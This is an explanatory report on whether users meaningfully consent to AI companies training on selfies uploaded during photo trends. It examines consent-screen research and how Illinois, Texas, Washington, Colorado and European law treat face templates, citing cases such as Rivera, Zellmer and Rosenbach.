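People who want to join a trend have to act quickly, because a portrait posted a month late looks odd. At the height of the Ghibli craze, ChatGPT gained as many users in an hour as it had in its first five days, according to RMIT Vietnam's *Ghibli-style AI art, ethics and culture*. These new users at least saw OpenAI's terms shortly before they uploaded a picture, but they had good reason to rush through them.

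Existing users had no such moment. ChatGPT did not accept images until autumn 2023, and people who joined before then may have agreed to later versions of the terms only by continuing to use it. The terms they last deliberately agreed to may therefore have been for a product that could not receive photos.

### Unread terms and consent screens

Agreement at sign-up would count for more if people read the terms. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Three-quarters chose a "quick join" button and skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. NameDrop's terms of service, which appeared on everyone's screen, required users to hand over their first-born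 child as payment and allowed the company to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Some 98% of participants missed these clauses.

The students may have been less careful than usual because they were in a university study, but nothing suggests that people read more closely when they join a photo trend. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 23.7% of participants said they had read their chatbot's privacy policy. The true share is probably lower. The researchers cite a British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to a privacy policy.

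Shorter notices alone do not solve the problem, because the design of a screen can change people's answers. In a 2019 study, Christine Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by other companies if the notice listed each purpose separately, with every option switched off by default. In a 2020 experiment with 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People who want a portrait, like visitors to a website, are usually trying to get past the notice.

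Default settings can also opt people out of AI training without their making a choice. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined the signals that website owners can use to tell AI companies not to train on their pages. On lists of Czech and Slovak sites, about three-quarters of the opt-outs came from a single platform that had switched the signal on for its customers. Leaving a default in place is hardly proof that these owners object to training, or that ChatGPT users agree to it.

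People appear more likely to refuse when the choice is fairer. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, an AI tool that helps small businesses write plans. Before using it, people saw a notice about giving their data to the researchers, with the options "Opt in", "Opt out" and "Learn more". The tool worked fully whichever they chose. Eighteen of the 48 users (37.5%) opted out, whereas 7.1% of Malki and colleagues' participants had turned off training. The comparison is rough, since BizChat had few users and wanted the data for research. Even so, it was evidently possible to offer a clear choice without restricting the tool for people who refused.

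Consent to training is about as freely given with ChatGPT as with BizChat, since users can refuse and still get the portrait. Unlike BizChat, ChatGPT does not ask users about training before they upload.

### Can individual consent do this work?

Some scholars think better notices cannot fix the problems with consent. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American law professor Daniel Solove criticized the idea that people can protect their privacy by weighing the pros and cons each time someone wants their data. People do not read notices, often misunderstand those they do read, and judge risks poorly. Even a careful, well-informed person would have too many organizations to deal with. Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can also reveal a great deal in combination, and much of the harm depends on later uses that nobody can foresee when the data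 is shared.

Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that consent to the use of personal data is a fiction most of the time. American law often treats people as having agreed because they did not object. European law requires a clear act of agreement, but Solove thinks this fails too, because people cannot understand what algorithms will do with their data and would be overwhelmed by requests if every organization asked properly. He thinks the law should treat such consent as murky, somewhere between full agreement and none, and let companies do less with the data than full agreement would allow.

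Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) apply similar criticisms to generative AI in *From Clicks to Consensus*. They argue that consent notices deal with the moment of collection and work poorly when a company later reuses the data to train a model. This criticism applies most clearly to old photos that a company decides to train on years afterwards. It applies less to a selfie uploaded to ChatGPT today, because OpenAI's policy already mentions training.

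Photo trends are in some ways an easier case than the ones Solove has in mind. The user uploads one picture to one company, and a single sentence beside the upload button could explain that the company may train on it. Most of the facts that survey respondents did not know are ones a company could state this plainly. Combination is still a problem, especially in the caricature trend, where the selfie was added to years of conversations. Prediction is too, since neither the user nor the company knows what future models will be able to do with a face. A clear notice could not remove that uncertainty, but it would let people decide whether to accept it.

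Defenders of the present system can reply that users choose a service they value, can opt out, and have come to little harm. There is evidence for each claim. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study of chatbots in group chats, in which even users who knew a lot about the bots' access to data typically kept using them because they were useful. Malki and colleagues found that 73.9% of participants were slightly or not at all concerned about chats being used to train AI, the lowest level of concern for any of ten scenarios, and that most of those who knew about the opt-out had not used it. Alarms about photo apps have also been wrong. During the FaceApp craze, a software developer mistakenly warned that the app was uploading all the pictures on people's phones, as Snopes' *If You Used FaceApp, Do Russians Now Own All of Your Photographs?* (2019) explains.

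Using a service shows that someone accepts a condition only if they know about it. People who know about the training setting and leave it on have made a choice, and it would be condescending to insist that they cannot have meant it. But use is not evidence of consent from people who have never heard of the setting. On Grosse and Ebert's figures, about one in seven regular users knew they could opt out.

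The lack of reported harm is only partly reassuring, because nobody could easily trace a later injury to one selfie in a training set, so such injuries would rarely be reported even if they occurred. Consent also matters apart from harm. A neighbour who borrows a bicycle without asking has done something wrong even if they return it undamaged, though most people would consider it a small wrong.

Chatbot users seem to care about being asked. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared users' conversations with another organization. The researchers varied the recipient, purpose and conditions of the sharing. Participants found it more acceptable when the users had given informed consent or when the data was anonymous or stripped of identifying details. The recipient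 and the purpose, which in some scenarios was training future AI models, made no detectable difference. This counts slightly against the view that consent must be specific to a purpose, though the researchers suggest participants may have objected to sharing of any kind.

The same participants behaved less cautiously than their answers suggested. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. A defender of the companies could fairly say that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than a questionnaire. That argument is harder to make about training on faces, because researchers have asked about faces and training only separately. Malki and colleagues' participants were relaxed about training on their chats and very unwilling to share their photos, but nobody asked them about a company training on a photo of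 their face.

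## When does a photo of a face become biometric data in law?

A selfie is rarely biometric data in law when someone uploads it. It can become biometric data when software measures the face, but laws differ over which measurements count. An AI portrait tool has to turn the face into numbers, so whether a biometric law applies depends on what a company could do with those numbers and, in Illinois, also on the judge.

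### The definitions in Illinois, Texas and Europe

In the United States, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) matters most because individuals can sue under it. Texas has a similar law on the capture or use of biometric identifiers (CUBI), but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Europe defines biometric data in a general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept that wording after leaving the EU. The table compares the three laws, using the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* and *Key data protection concepts*, a guide from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

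| | BIPA | CUBI | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | Biometric identifier | Biometric identifier | Biometric data |
| What counts for a face | A "scan of hand or face geometry" | A "record of hand or face geometry" | Personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's characteristics |
| Photographs | Excluded by name | Not mentioned in the definition | Biometric only after processing that allows unique identification |
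| Must the data be able to identify someone? | Not stated for identifiers, and courts disagree | Not stated | Yes |
| If the data falls outside the definition | BIPA does not apply | CUBI does not apply | The ordinary rules for personal data still apply |

BIPA has a second category, biometric information, which means information based on a biometric identifier that a company uses to identify someone. This category does not cover information derived from excluded items such as photographs. BIPA does not define "face geometry", and much of the litigation is about its meaning.

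Someone could argue that a sharp frontal photo is itself a record of face geometry under the Texas law, because it records where the eyes, nose and mouth are. Another subsection gives this reading some support by referring to an image "containing one or more biometric identifiers", but the phrase may only mean that software could extract an identifier from the image. A court would probably hesitate to accept the wider reading, because it would make every business with customer photos on file a collector of biometrics. Either way, Texas now exempts much AI development from the law.

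PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a guide to the GDPR, quotes Recital 51, an explanatory passage that precedes the regulation's articles. Under the recital, photographs count as biometric data only when an organization processes them by technical means that allow it to identify or authenticate a person uniquely. Article 4(14), which defines biometric data, gives "facial images" as an example. The two passages are compatible if the example means images processed in this way.

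The ICO explains that, under the GDPR, data is biometric because of its own qualities, whatever an organization does with it. Biometric data becomes special category data, which has stricter rules, only when the organization uses it to identify someone uniquely.

### Scans made from photographs

BIPA excludes photographs, but that may not keep it from applying to photo trends. Google relied on this exclusion in a dispute over its photo storage service, Google Photos. Lindabeth Rivera had no account there, but someone in Illinois took about eleven pictures of her on a phone that uploaded them automatically. She alleged that Google had scanned each picture, made a face template and used it to group the photos of her. Google replied that only a scan of a person who is physically present could count, and pointed out that BIPA excludes both photographs and information derived from them.

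Judge Edmond Chang of the Northern District of Illinois, a federal trial court, rejected this argument in *Rivera v. Google, Inc.* (2017). He reasoned that BIPA lists certain measurements without specifying how a company must take them. A fingerprint is still a fingerprint whether it is taken in ink or digitally, and he saw no reason to treat a face differently. The exclusion of derived information appears only in the definition of biometric information, so Google could not use it to narrow the list of biometric identifiers. He also gave little weight to the exclusion of photographs, because the same sentence excludes written signatures, which nobody would mistake for a fingerprint or face scan. He thought the legislature had included some items just to be sure.

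BIPA still did not cover the photo itself. Chang wrote that Google would not have violated the law if it had only stored the pictures and never measured the faces. He compared this to a journalist recording someone's voice without making a voiceprint.

Chang was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he had to take Rivera's description of the technology as true. He noted that the evidence might later show that Google was doing something else, but the court never settled that point. Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds* reports that Google won in December 2018 because the alleged collection had not caused the kind of injury required to sue in federal court.

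Clearview AI made the same argument about photographs. The plaintiffs alleged that it had copied more than three billion photos from the internet, scanned the faces and built a database that let customers look up a stranger by uploading a picture. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022). She adopted Chang's reasoning and observed that Illinois courts had uniformly rejected the defence.

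Clearview also claimed a free-speech right to analyse pictures that were already public. Coleman answered that the photos were public but the measurements Clearview took from them were not. By her reasoning, someone who posts a finished portrait on Instagram has not published the template that a company could compute from it.

Both companies allegedly used the numbers to recognize people, Google to sort an album and Clearview to identify strangers. Neither ruling settles how the law treats software that encodes a face for another purpose.

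### A hash and a face signature

Two rulings in June 2024 dealt with data further from ordinary face recognition. In one, Mark Martell had uploaded a picture of himself to X, which checked it with PhotoDNA. This Microsoft software turns an image into a hash and compares it with the hashes of other images. Martell argued that hashing a picture that includes a face necessarily involves scanning the face.

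In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), Judge Sunil Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claim for two reasons. First, he found that Martell had given no facts to suggest that PhotoDNA located or measured his face, since the hash might simply represent the whole picture. Harjani added that BIPA could apply if the software did scan faces and save the results in the hash. Second, he held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone, reasoning that a business could not otherwise notify the person and obtain their consent.

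The finding about hashes seems right. Goldman (2024), in *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?*, writes that Martell's theory makes no sense technologically. Reason reported that the judge left Martell free to file a better complaint. Harjani's point about notice is less convincing for photo trends. A company can put a notice beside the upload button without recognizing a face, and the person in a selfie is usually the one who would read it. His argument is stronger for bystanders and friends in the picture.

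Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photos of him, and he sued its owner, Meta, over a feature called Tag Suggestions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described the feature in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Like other face recognition software, Tag Suggestions first turned each face in an uploaded photo into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored face templates, but only those of users who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the uploader. It then deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match.

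The trial judge had ruled for Meta because the judge thought it unreasonable to make the company get consent from total strangers. The appeal judges disagreed, because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" biometrics and therefore covers people without an account. They still ruled for Meta because they concluded that a face signature could not identify Zellmer and so was not a biometric identifier.

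The judges began with the ordinary meaning of "identifier", something that identifies. They compared the case with one in which a woman had spread common irritants on the car door, mailbox and door knob of her husband's mistress. The US Supreme Court had declined to treat the irritants as a "chemical weapon", although they fell within the literal definition. The judges added that every item on BIPA's list is unique to one person, and that another part of the act treats biometrics like other information that can "uniquely identify" someone.

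The evidence about the technology came mainly from a Facebook product manager, who said that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that the software did not save signatures. Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict a person's age and gender. The judges replied that age and gender do not identify an individual, and that the system had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

This reasoning gives too much weight to reverse-engineering. Software can recognize a template's owner by comparing it with another template, without turning it back into a face, and Tag Suggestions made this kind of comparison with each signature. Meta apparently could not recognize Zellmer because it had no template of him to compare, not because his signature contained too little information. If so, the same kind of signature could identify a user who had turned on face recognition, and an outsider with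 a compatible template of Zellmer might have been able to identify him.

The judges did distinguish between a company that cannot identify people and one that chooses not to. In an earlier case, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, Apple argued that its Photos app did not use face scans to identify anyone. The trial court held that BIPA applied if Apple could have used them that way. A higher court later vacated that judgment on other grounds, but the Ninth Circuit found the reasoning persuasive. An AI company's promise not to recognize anybody might therefore not be enough to avoid BIPA.

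### Who must be able to identify the person?

Judges have answered this question differently, and a plaintiff's chances depend heavily on which answer a court accepts. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) cites two federal judges in Illinois who did not require the data to identify anyone. In *Konow v. Brink's* and *Brown v. AS Beauty*, both decided shortly before *Zellmer*, they followed the text of the act, which mentions identification in its definition of biometric information but not in its definition of a biometric identifier.

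Trial courts that cited *Zellmer* in the following months went to the opposite extreme. They required that the company collecting the data be able to identify the person, although the Ninth Circuit had not demanded this. Ferrero proposes a middle course, under which the data must be able to identify someone uniquely, but it doesn't matter who could make the identification. Otherwise a company with no names on file could collect face scans freely and pass them to a data broker that has the names. The middle course fits BIPA's purpose better, though companies can object that it would make them answerable for what somebody else might do. BIPA exists largely because people cannot replace a compromised face, whoever misuses the data.

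When Ferrero wrote, the Illinois Supreme Court had not ruled on the question. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that the Ninth Circuit is not normally considered the leading expert on an Illinois statute. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (August 2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, expressly assumed without deciding that the face templates were biometric identifiers or information. It decided the case instead on who controls data stored on a phone.

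There is also disagreement about what "geometry" means. Older face recognition software measured distances between landmarks such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose. Newer software uses AI to turn the picture into numbers that need not correspond to any of those distances. In *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action*, a commentary on a law firm's blog, Maatman, Donoho and Zmick suggest that *Martell* will make it hard to prove that the newer kind scans face geometry. They also cite a 2018 ruling against Facebook in which expert witnesses disagreed on this point and the judge left it to a jury. If only the older method counted as scanning geometry, as the companies argue, BIPA would cover the crude systems of 2008 but not the far more accurate ones that replaced them. That would be a strange result for a law whose drafters worried that the effects of biometric technology were not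 yet fully known.

Courts have ruled both ways on tools that process a face without recognizing it. Maatman and colleagues list two cases in which judges dismissed claims about virtual try-on, which shows customers how make-up or glasses would look on them. In other cases, judges allowed claims over software that checks passport photos and software that looks for fevers and face masks. Like AI portrait tools, try-on tools alter a picture of the user's face for the user's own benefit. In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit revived a try-on lawsuit against the glasses company Gunnar Optiks, according to DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. That appeal concerned BIPA's health care exemption, as the title of Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* indicates, so it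 offers little guidance on what counts as a scan of face geometry.

### Three ways to turn a face into numbers

FaceNet, a face recognition system that Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin of Google described in 2015, uses a template of 128 numbers for each face. It learned to match faces from sets of three pictures, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Lighting and expression vary between photos of one person, so this training favours features that stay the same. None of the numbers has to be a physical measurement, such as the width of a nose, so lawyers can argue about whether such a system measures face geometry.

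A general image model encodes the whole picture. OpenAI trained CLIP, published in 2021, on 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP learned to turn each picture into a list of numbers similar to the list for its text. The list for a selfie reflects the sofa, the sunglasses and the smile as well as the face, so two people photographed on the same sofa may get more similar lists than one person photographed in two places.

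General models can still recognize some people. When OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on photos of celebrities, it chose the correct name 59.2% of the time from 100 options and 43.3% from 1,000. It had probably learned these faces from captions that named them. Most people who join a photo trend are not famous enough to be recognized this way, but a model might still tell that two photos show the same unnamed person. In 2025, Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel used standard collections of face photos to test openly available models that handle both images and text. These were less accurate than specialized recognition systems, though newer models of this kind may have narrowed the gap.

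A commercial chatbot's behavior is poor evidence of what its underlying model could do. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early ChatGPT model that accepted images, OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. These refusals protect users from strangers trying to identify them from a picture. They might help OpenAI less in an Illinois court that followed *Hazlitt*, because they show only that the company has chosen not to identify people.

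Some portrait tools add a dedicated face encoder, since a general encoding can lose the small details that make a likeness convincing. InstantID, a research tool published in 2024, passes the user's photo through a face recognition network, which produces a list of numbers normally used for matching faces. An image generator then uses this list as a description of the person to draw. InstantID also uses the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth to place the face in the new picture. The list is in effect a face template, and someone who kept it could use it for matching, although InstantID itself does not look anyone up.

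OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT encodes a selfie, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a face encoder. A good likeness doesn't prove that it uses one, because a large general model might learn to preserve faces from enough examples. A company could also run separate face software on uploads, such as to estimate whether someone is a child, and no one could tell from the finished portrait. A company that is sued might have to disclose these details, but many BIPA cases end before that stage.

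### One selfie under three laws

Suppose Ana uploads the same selfie to three services where she has an account in her own name. The first is an online photo album that groups pictures by person. The second is a chatbot whose general image model redraws her as she might have looked in 1985. The third is a portrait app with a face encoder. The table shows how each law would probably classify the data if she lived where that law applies, leaving aside whether she has consented.

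| | BIPA | CUBI | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo album | Probably applies | Probably applies | Biometric data, and special category data because the album uses it to recognize her |
| Chatbot with a general image model | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply, though the wording leaves some doubt | Personal data, and biometric data only if the encoding could single her out |
| Portrait app with a face encoder | Disputed | Arguable, but the AI exemption may remove it | Probably biometric data, but not special category data if the app only redraws her |

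The photo album is the easiest case to judge because it does what Rivera accused Google of doing. *Zellmer* would not help the company much, since the album keeps a template of Ana under her account and can find her in the next picture she uploads. The company's best remaining argument in Illinois would be that an AI-made template is not a scan of face geometry.

The chatbot's encoding is more like the hash in *Martell*, because both represent a whole picture. But a PhotoDNA hash can only find copies of an image, while the chatbot's encoding must contain enough detail to redraw Ana's face, and perhaps enough to match it with another photo. To win under BIPA, she would need evidence that the software measured her face, and she is unlikely to have any. She would have less to prove in Europe, because her selfie is personal data however the model encodes it.

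The outcome of Ana's claim against the portrait app in Illinois could depend on the judge. The judges in *Konow* and *Brown* would presumably ask only whether the app had scanned her face geometry, and an app that locates her eyes, nose and mouth comes close to doing so. Under Ferrero's approach, BIPA would apply to such a scan because someone could use the list of numbers to find Ana in other pictures. Even a judge who required the company itself to be able to identify her might let the claim proceed because, unlike Meta with Zellmer, the company knows whose account the selfie came from and could compare the list with one made from her next upload. The company could respond that it deletes the list as soon as the portrait is finished. The Ninth Circuit left open whether creating a face signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

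Under the GDPR, the same list probably counts as biometric data because it results from technical processing and could identify Ana uniquely. The app uses it only to draw her, so under the ICO's interpretation it is not special category data. It would become special category data if the company started using it to check whether she had opened a second account.

Suppose the chatbot company also keeps Ana's selfie in a training set. Under the reasoning in *Rivera*, storing the picture does not make it a biometric identifier, no matter how long the company keeps it. Training an image model on it probably doesn't either, unless the company extracts a face template in the process. If the company ran face recognition software on the stored file years later, BIPA could apply from then on, but Ana would have no obvious way to find out.

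## Is a click enough under American biometric laws?

A click can be enough, even in Illinois, if the user clicks to accept a notice that describes the face scan. Accepting general terms of use is probably not enough there, because Illinois's BIPA requires companies to give people specific information before collecting a biometric identifier. Texas and Washington require less, while Colorado limits what a company can do to people who refuse. All four laws apply only if the software produces data they cover, so the examples here assume a portrait app that computes a face template from the user's selfie.

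### What Illinois requires before a face scan

Section 15(b) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to do three things before it collects a person's biometric identifier. The company must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, state in writing the specific purpose and length of time for which it will collect, store and use it, and receive a written release from the person.

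A company can easily fail the first condition by being vague. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, phone owners pointed out that Samsung's privacy policy said it "may collect" biometrics. The judges replied that this didn't show Samsung had collected theirs. They did not consider whether this wording would work as notice, but it seems no better for that purpose, because someone who reads that a company may collect biometrics still doesn't know whether it is scanning the photo they are about to upload.

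The second condition should rule out catch-all purposes such as "improving our services", which could cover both fixing a crash and training a new model. A company that wants to draw a portrait and train on the face template has to disclose both uses. The length of time is harder to state for training, because companies often keep training data indefinitely.

BIPA originally defined a written release as "informed written consent" or, for employees, a release signed as a condition of employment. According to the law firm Benesch, courts avoided deciding whether this required ink on paper. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2979* (2024) settled this by adding electronic signatures, which can be any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record "with the intent to sign". Tapping "I agree" below a notice can therefore count, but tapping an upload arrow probably doesn't,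 because the user intends to send a photo and may have no record in front of them to sign.

The amended definition lists informed written consent and an electronic signature as alternatives, and only the first includes the word "informed". A company might argue that an electronic signature is valid even if the user knew nothing about the face scan. This argument would help it little, because it must meet the two notice conditions whatever form the release takes.

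A company also needs a release under section 15(b) only if it gains control of the face data. Samsung won because the plaintiffs gave no plausible reason to think that the templates ever left their phones. The judges compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a likeness, because the maker has no control over the artist's portraits. A company whose app computed templates on users' phones could use the same defence if it never received them. The defence would not help a company that computes templates on its own servers, which is where photos uploaded to ChatGPT or Gemini go.

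### Two consent screens

Suppose Ana opens the portrait app and sees this text above a "Continue" button:

> By continuing, you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy. We may use your content to provide and improve our services.

A court could well find that Ana signed electronically when she tapped the button, because she meant to accept the terms. But there is nothing on the screen about her face or a scan of it, and no specific purpose or length of time. Even if her tap counts as a release, the company has violated section 15(b) because it met neither of the notice conditions.

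The company would have a better case if the linked privacy policy fully described the scan. BIPA requires written notice but doesn't specify where it must appear, so a judge would have to decide whether the linked policy had informed Ana. Studies of online terms have found that few people open such pages, but American courts often enforce terms that users could have read and didn't.

A later version of the app displays a different notice, with buttons for "I agree" and "No thanks":

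> To draw your portrait, we will scan the geometry of your face in this photo and store the scan. We will use it only for this portrait and delete it within 24 hours.

If Ana taps "I agree", the company has met all three conditions with a two-sentence notice. But her release doesn't cover training on the scan, because the company told her it would use the scan only for the portrait. The company could add training to the notice, say how long it would keep the scan for that purpose, and ask her to agree to both uses.

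BIPA does not require a separate button for training. The company could ask Ana to accept both the portrait and the training with one tap, and refuse to draw the portrait unless she did. Her consent would then be informed but hardly free. The act also does not include a right to withdraw a release, although it sets deadlines for destroying biometric identifiers.

BIPA excludes photographs, so even the better screen leaves the company free to train an image model on the selfie itself, as opposed to the scan. A user who has just read a careful notice about a face scan might reasonably assume it covers everything the company will do with the picture.

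A release also cannot authorize every use of a face template. BIPA forbids companies to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a biometric identifier, even if the person consents. The meaning of "otherwise profit" is open to dispute, since almost any commercial app profits from its users' data in some sense.

Some real notices are more informative than Ana's first screen. Google tells people who use Gemini features in Google Photos that it uses their photos, videos and "face group labels", the names they give to people whose pictures the software has grouped. It also says it may make inferences, such as the ages of people in their main face groups. A reader can at least tell from this that software is analyzing faces. But a label such as "Mum" is different from the face template used to find her, and Illinois requires notice of the template.

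### Texas after its 2025 AI law

Under CUBI, a company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. The Texas Legislature did not require the notice to be in writing or to state a purpose or length of time, and it did not define consent. Ana's second screen would easily meet this standard. The company could defend the first more easily than in Illinois, but it still doesn't tell her there that the app is capturing anything from her face.

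The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), passed in 2025, amended CUBI from 1 January 2026. Under one of the changes, a company cannot treat people as having been informed and having consented just because an image of them is publicly available online, unless they made it public themselves. This protects someone whose friend posts a group photo, but it may weaken the position of people who share their own portraits during a trend. A company that scanned a portrait from a public Instagram account could argue that the user had consented by posting it.

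The provision removes a protection from people who post their own pictures, but it does not define posting as consent. Sending a selfie to a chatbot also doesn't make it public, so a company couldn't use this provision to claim consent to scan Ana's upload.

The other change matters more for AI companies. CUBI no longer applies to training on, processing or storing biometric identifiers to develop or offer AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A portrait app that only redraws faces probably qualifies for this exemption, so it may not need Ana's consent.

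The state could object that the exemption covers training, processing and storage but not capture, the act that requires consent. This reading is possible, but it would make the exemption of little use to companies, because they can't store a template without first obtaining it. The next subsection also refers to identifiers "captured for the purpose of training", which suggests that legislators expected the exemption to cover capture.

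CUBI still covers an online album that uses AI to find a particular person in a user's photos. It also covers some changes of purpose. For example, a company that captures face templates for training and later uses them to recognize shoppers becomes subject to the rules on possessing and destroying biometric identifiers and can face penalties. The subsection on later uses does not require the company to get consent from the people whose templates it already has, but scanning those people again in a shop would presumably count as a new capture and require consent.

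CUBI separately exempts AI systems that prevent fraud, harassment, security breaches and other illegal activity. Unlike the exemption for training, this one has no exception for identifying people. A company could therefore use face templates to detect duplicate accounts without asking for consent under CUBI, if it did so to prevent fraud.

Defenders of the training exemption can argue that training alone does not recognize anyone, and that biometric laws are mainly meant to regulate recognition. This fairly distinguishes an image generator from a face search engine. But a company that stores templates for training could later use them to recognize people, who may not know it has them.

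### Washington and Colorado

In Washington, a company may not need a click. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.375 RCW* (2017) requires companies to give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use before they enroll a biometric identifier in a database for a commercial purpose. Because the law joins these options with "or", notice alone may be enough. The section *Enrollment, disclosure, and retention of biometric identifiers* states that notice is not affirmative consent and that the kind of notice or consent required depends on the context.

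Washington's law probably wouldn't apply to Ana's portrait anyway. Hunton's *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact Biometric Privacy Law* explains that enrolling means making a reference template and storing it in a database that matches it to a specific person. An app that made a template, drew the picture and deleted the template would not be enrolling her. Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)*, a summary for education companies, notes that the law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs and data generated from them.

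If Washington's biometric privacy law applies, a company needs fresh consent to use a biometric identifier in a way that is materially inconsistent with the original terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017). The state's My Health My Data Act, a separate 2023 law, also covers some biometric data and allows individuals to sue.

Colorado's rules are closer to those in Illinois. The state's general privacy law already required consent for biometric data that a company might use to identify someone, according to Byte Back's *Colorado Legislature Passes Biometric Privacy Bill* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), which took effect on 1 July 2025, also requires a company to tell people clearly, before it collects a biometric identifier, that it is collecting it, why, how long it will keep it, and whether it will pass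 it to a contractor.

Colorado uses "biometric identifier" for data that a company could use to identify someone, including a face template, and "biometric data" for identifiers that it actually uses or intends to use that way. Inside Privacy's *Colorado Privacy Act Amended to Include Biometric Data Provisions* describes the law as requiring notice and consent for biometric identifiers, but the bill's consent clause mentions only biometric data. Read literally, the bill would require a portrait app that never identifies anyone to tell Ana about the template, but might not require her consent to make it.

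Where Colorado requires consent, a click on general terms is not enough. The state's privacy law excludes this kind of acceptance from its definition of consent, along with agreement obtained through manipulative design. Ana's first screen would therefore not obtain valid consent, even if the linked terms fully described the face scan.

Colorado also does more than the other states to protect people who say no. A company may not refuse someone a product or service because they won't agree to the use of a biometric identifier, unless it needs the identifier to provide it. It also may not charge more or provide lower quality to people who exercise their rights. If Ana's app needs a template to produce a good likeness, the company can refuse to make her portrait without one. But it could not withhold the portrait because she refused to let it train on the template, since it doesn't need that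 training to draw her. This closely matches the requirement that meaningful consent be freely given, although it would not stop the company from training on the photo itself.

The bill also bars a company from buying a biometric identifier unless it pays the person concerned, obtains consent and keeps the purchase unrelated to any product or service. This would seem to rule out offering free portraits in return for face templates, if a court treated the exchange as a purchase.

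| | Illinois | Texas | Washington | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before collecting face data, a company must | Give written notice of the collection, purpose and length of time, and get a written release | Inform the person and get consent | Give notice, get consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use | Give notice of the collection, purpose, length of time and any sharing with contractors; get consent if the data is for identification |
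| Is a click on general terms enough? | Probably not | Doubtful | Possibly | Not where the law requires consent |
| Can it refuse service to people who say no? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it needs the identifier to provide the service |
| Who can enforce the law? | The people affected | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and district attorneys |

Colorado has the fairest rules on refusal, but users there cannot sue if they never received a notice. Users in Texas cannot sue either, though the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. In both states, the law's effect on photo trends depends on whether officials enforce it. Illinois lets people sue under BIPA, which has made ignoring that law far more expensive.

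### What a missing release can cost

In 2014, Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son Alexander went to a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip and scanned his thumb to collect a season pass. When he came home without paperwork, he explained that the park did "it all by fingerprint now". Neither of them had signed a release. Six Flags argued that Alexander couldn't sue because he had suffered no actual harm.

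In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) gives people "the power to say no by withholding consent", and that a company takes this power away when it skips the required steps. People can therefore sue over a violation without proving any further harm. But federal courts have their own rules on injury, and Google won *Rivera* under those rules in 2018.

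A person who wins a BIPA lawsuit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are greater. Courts can also award legal fees and order the company to change its practices. Since BIPA provides these sums "for each violation", the total depends on whether repeated scans of the same person count as one violation or several.

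Latrina Cothron, a manager at the fast-food chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to use a work computer and see her pay stubs. She said the company didn't ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees.

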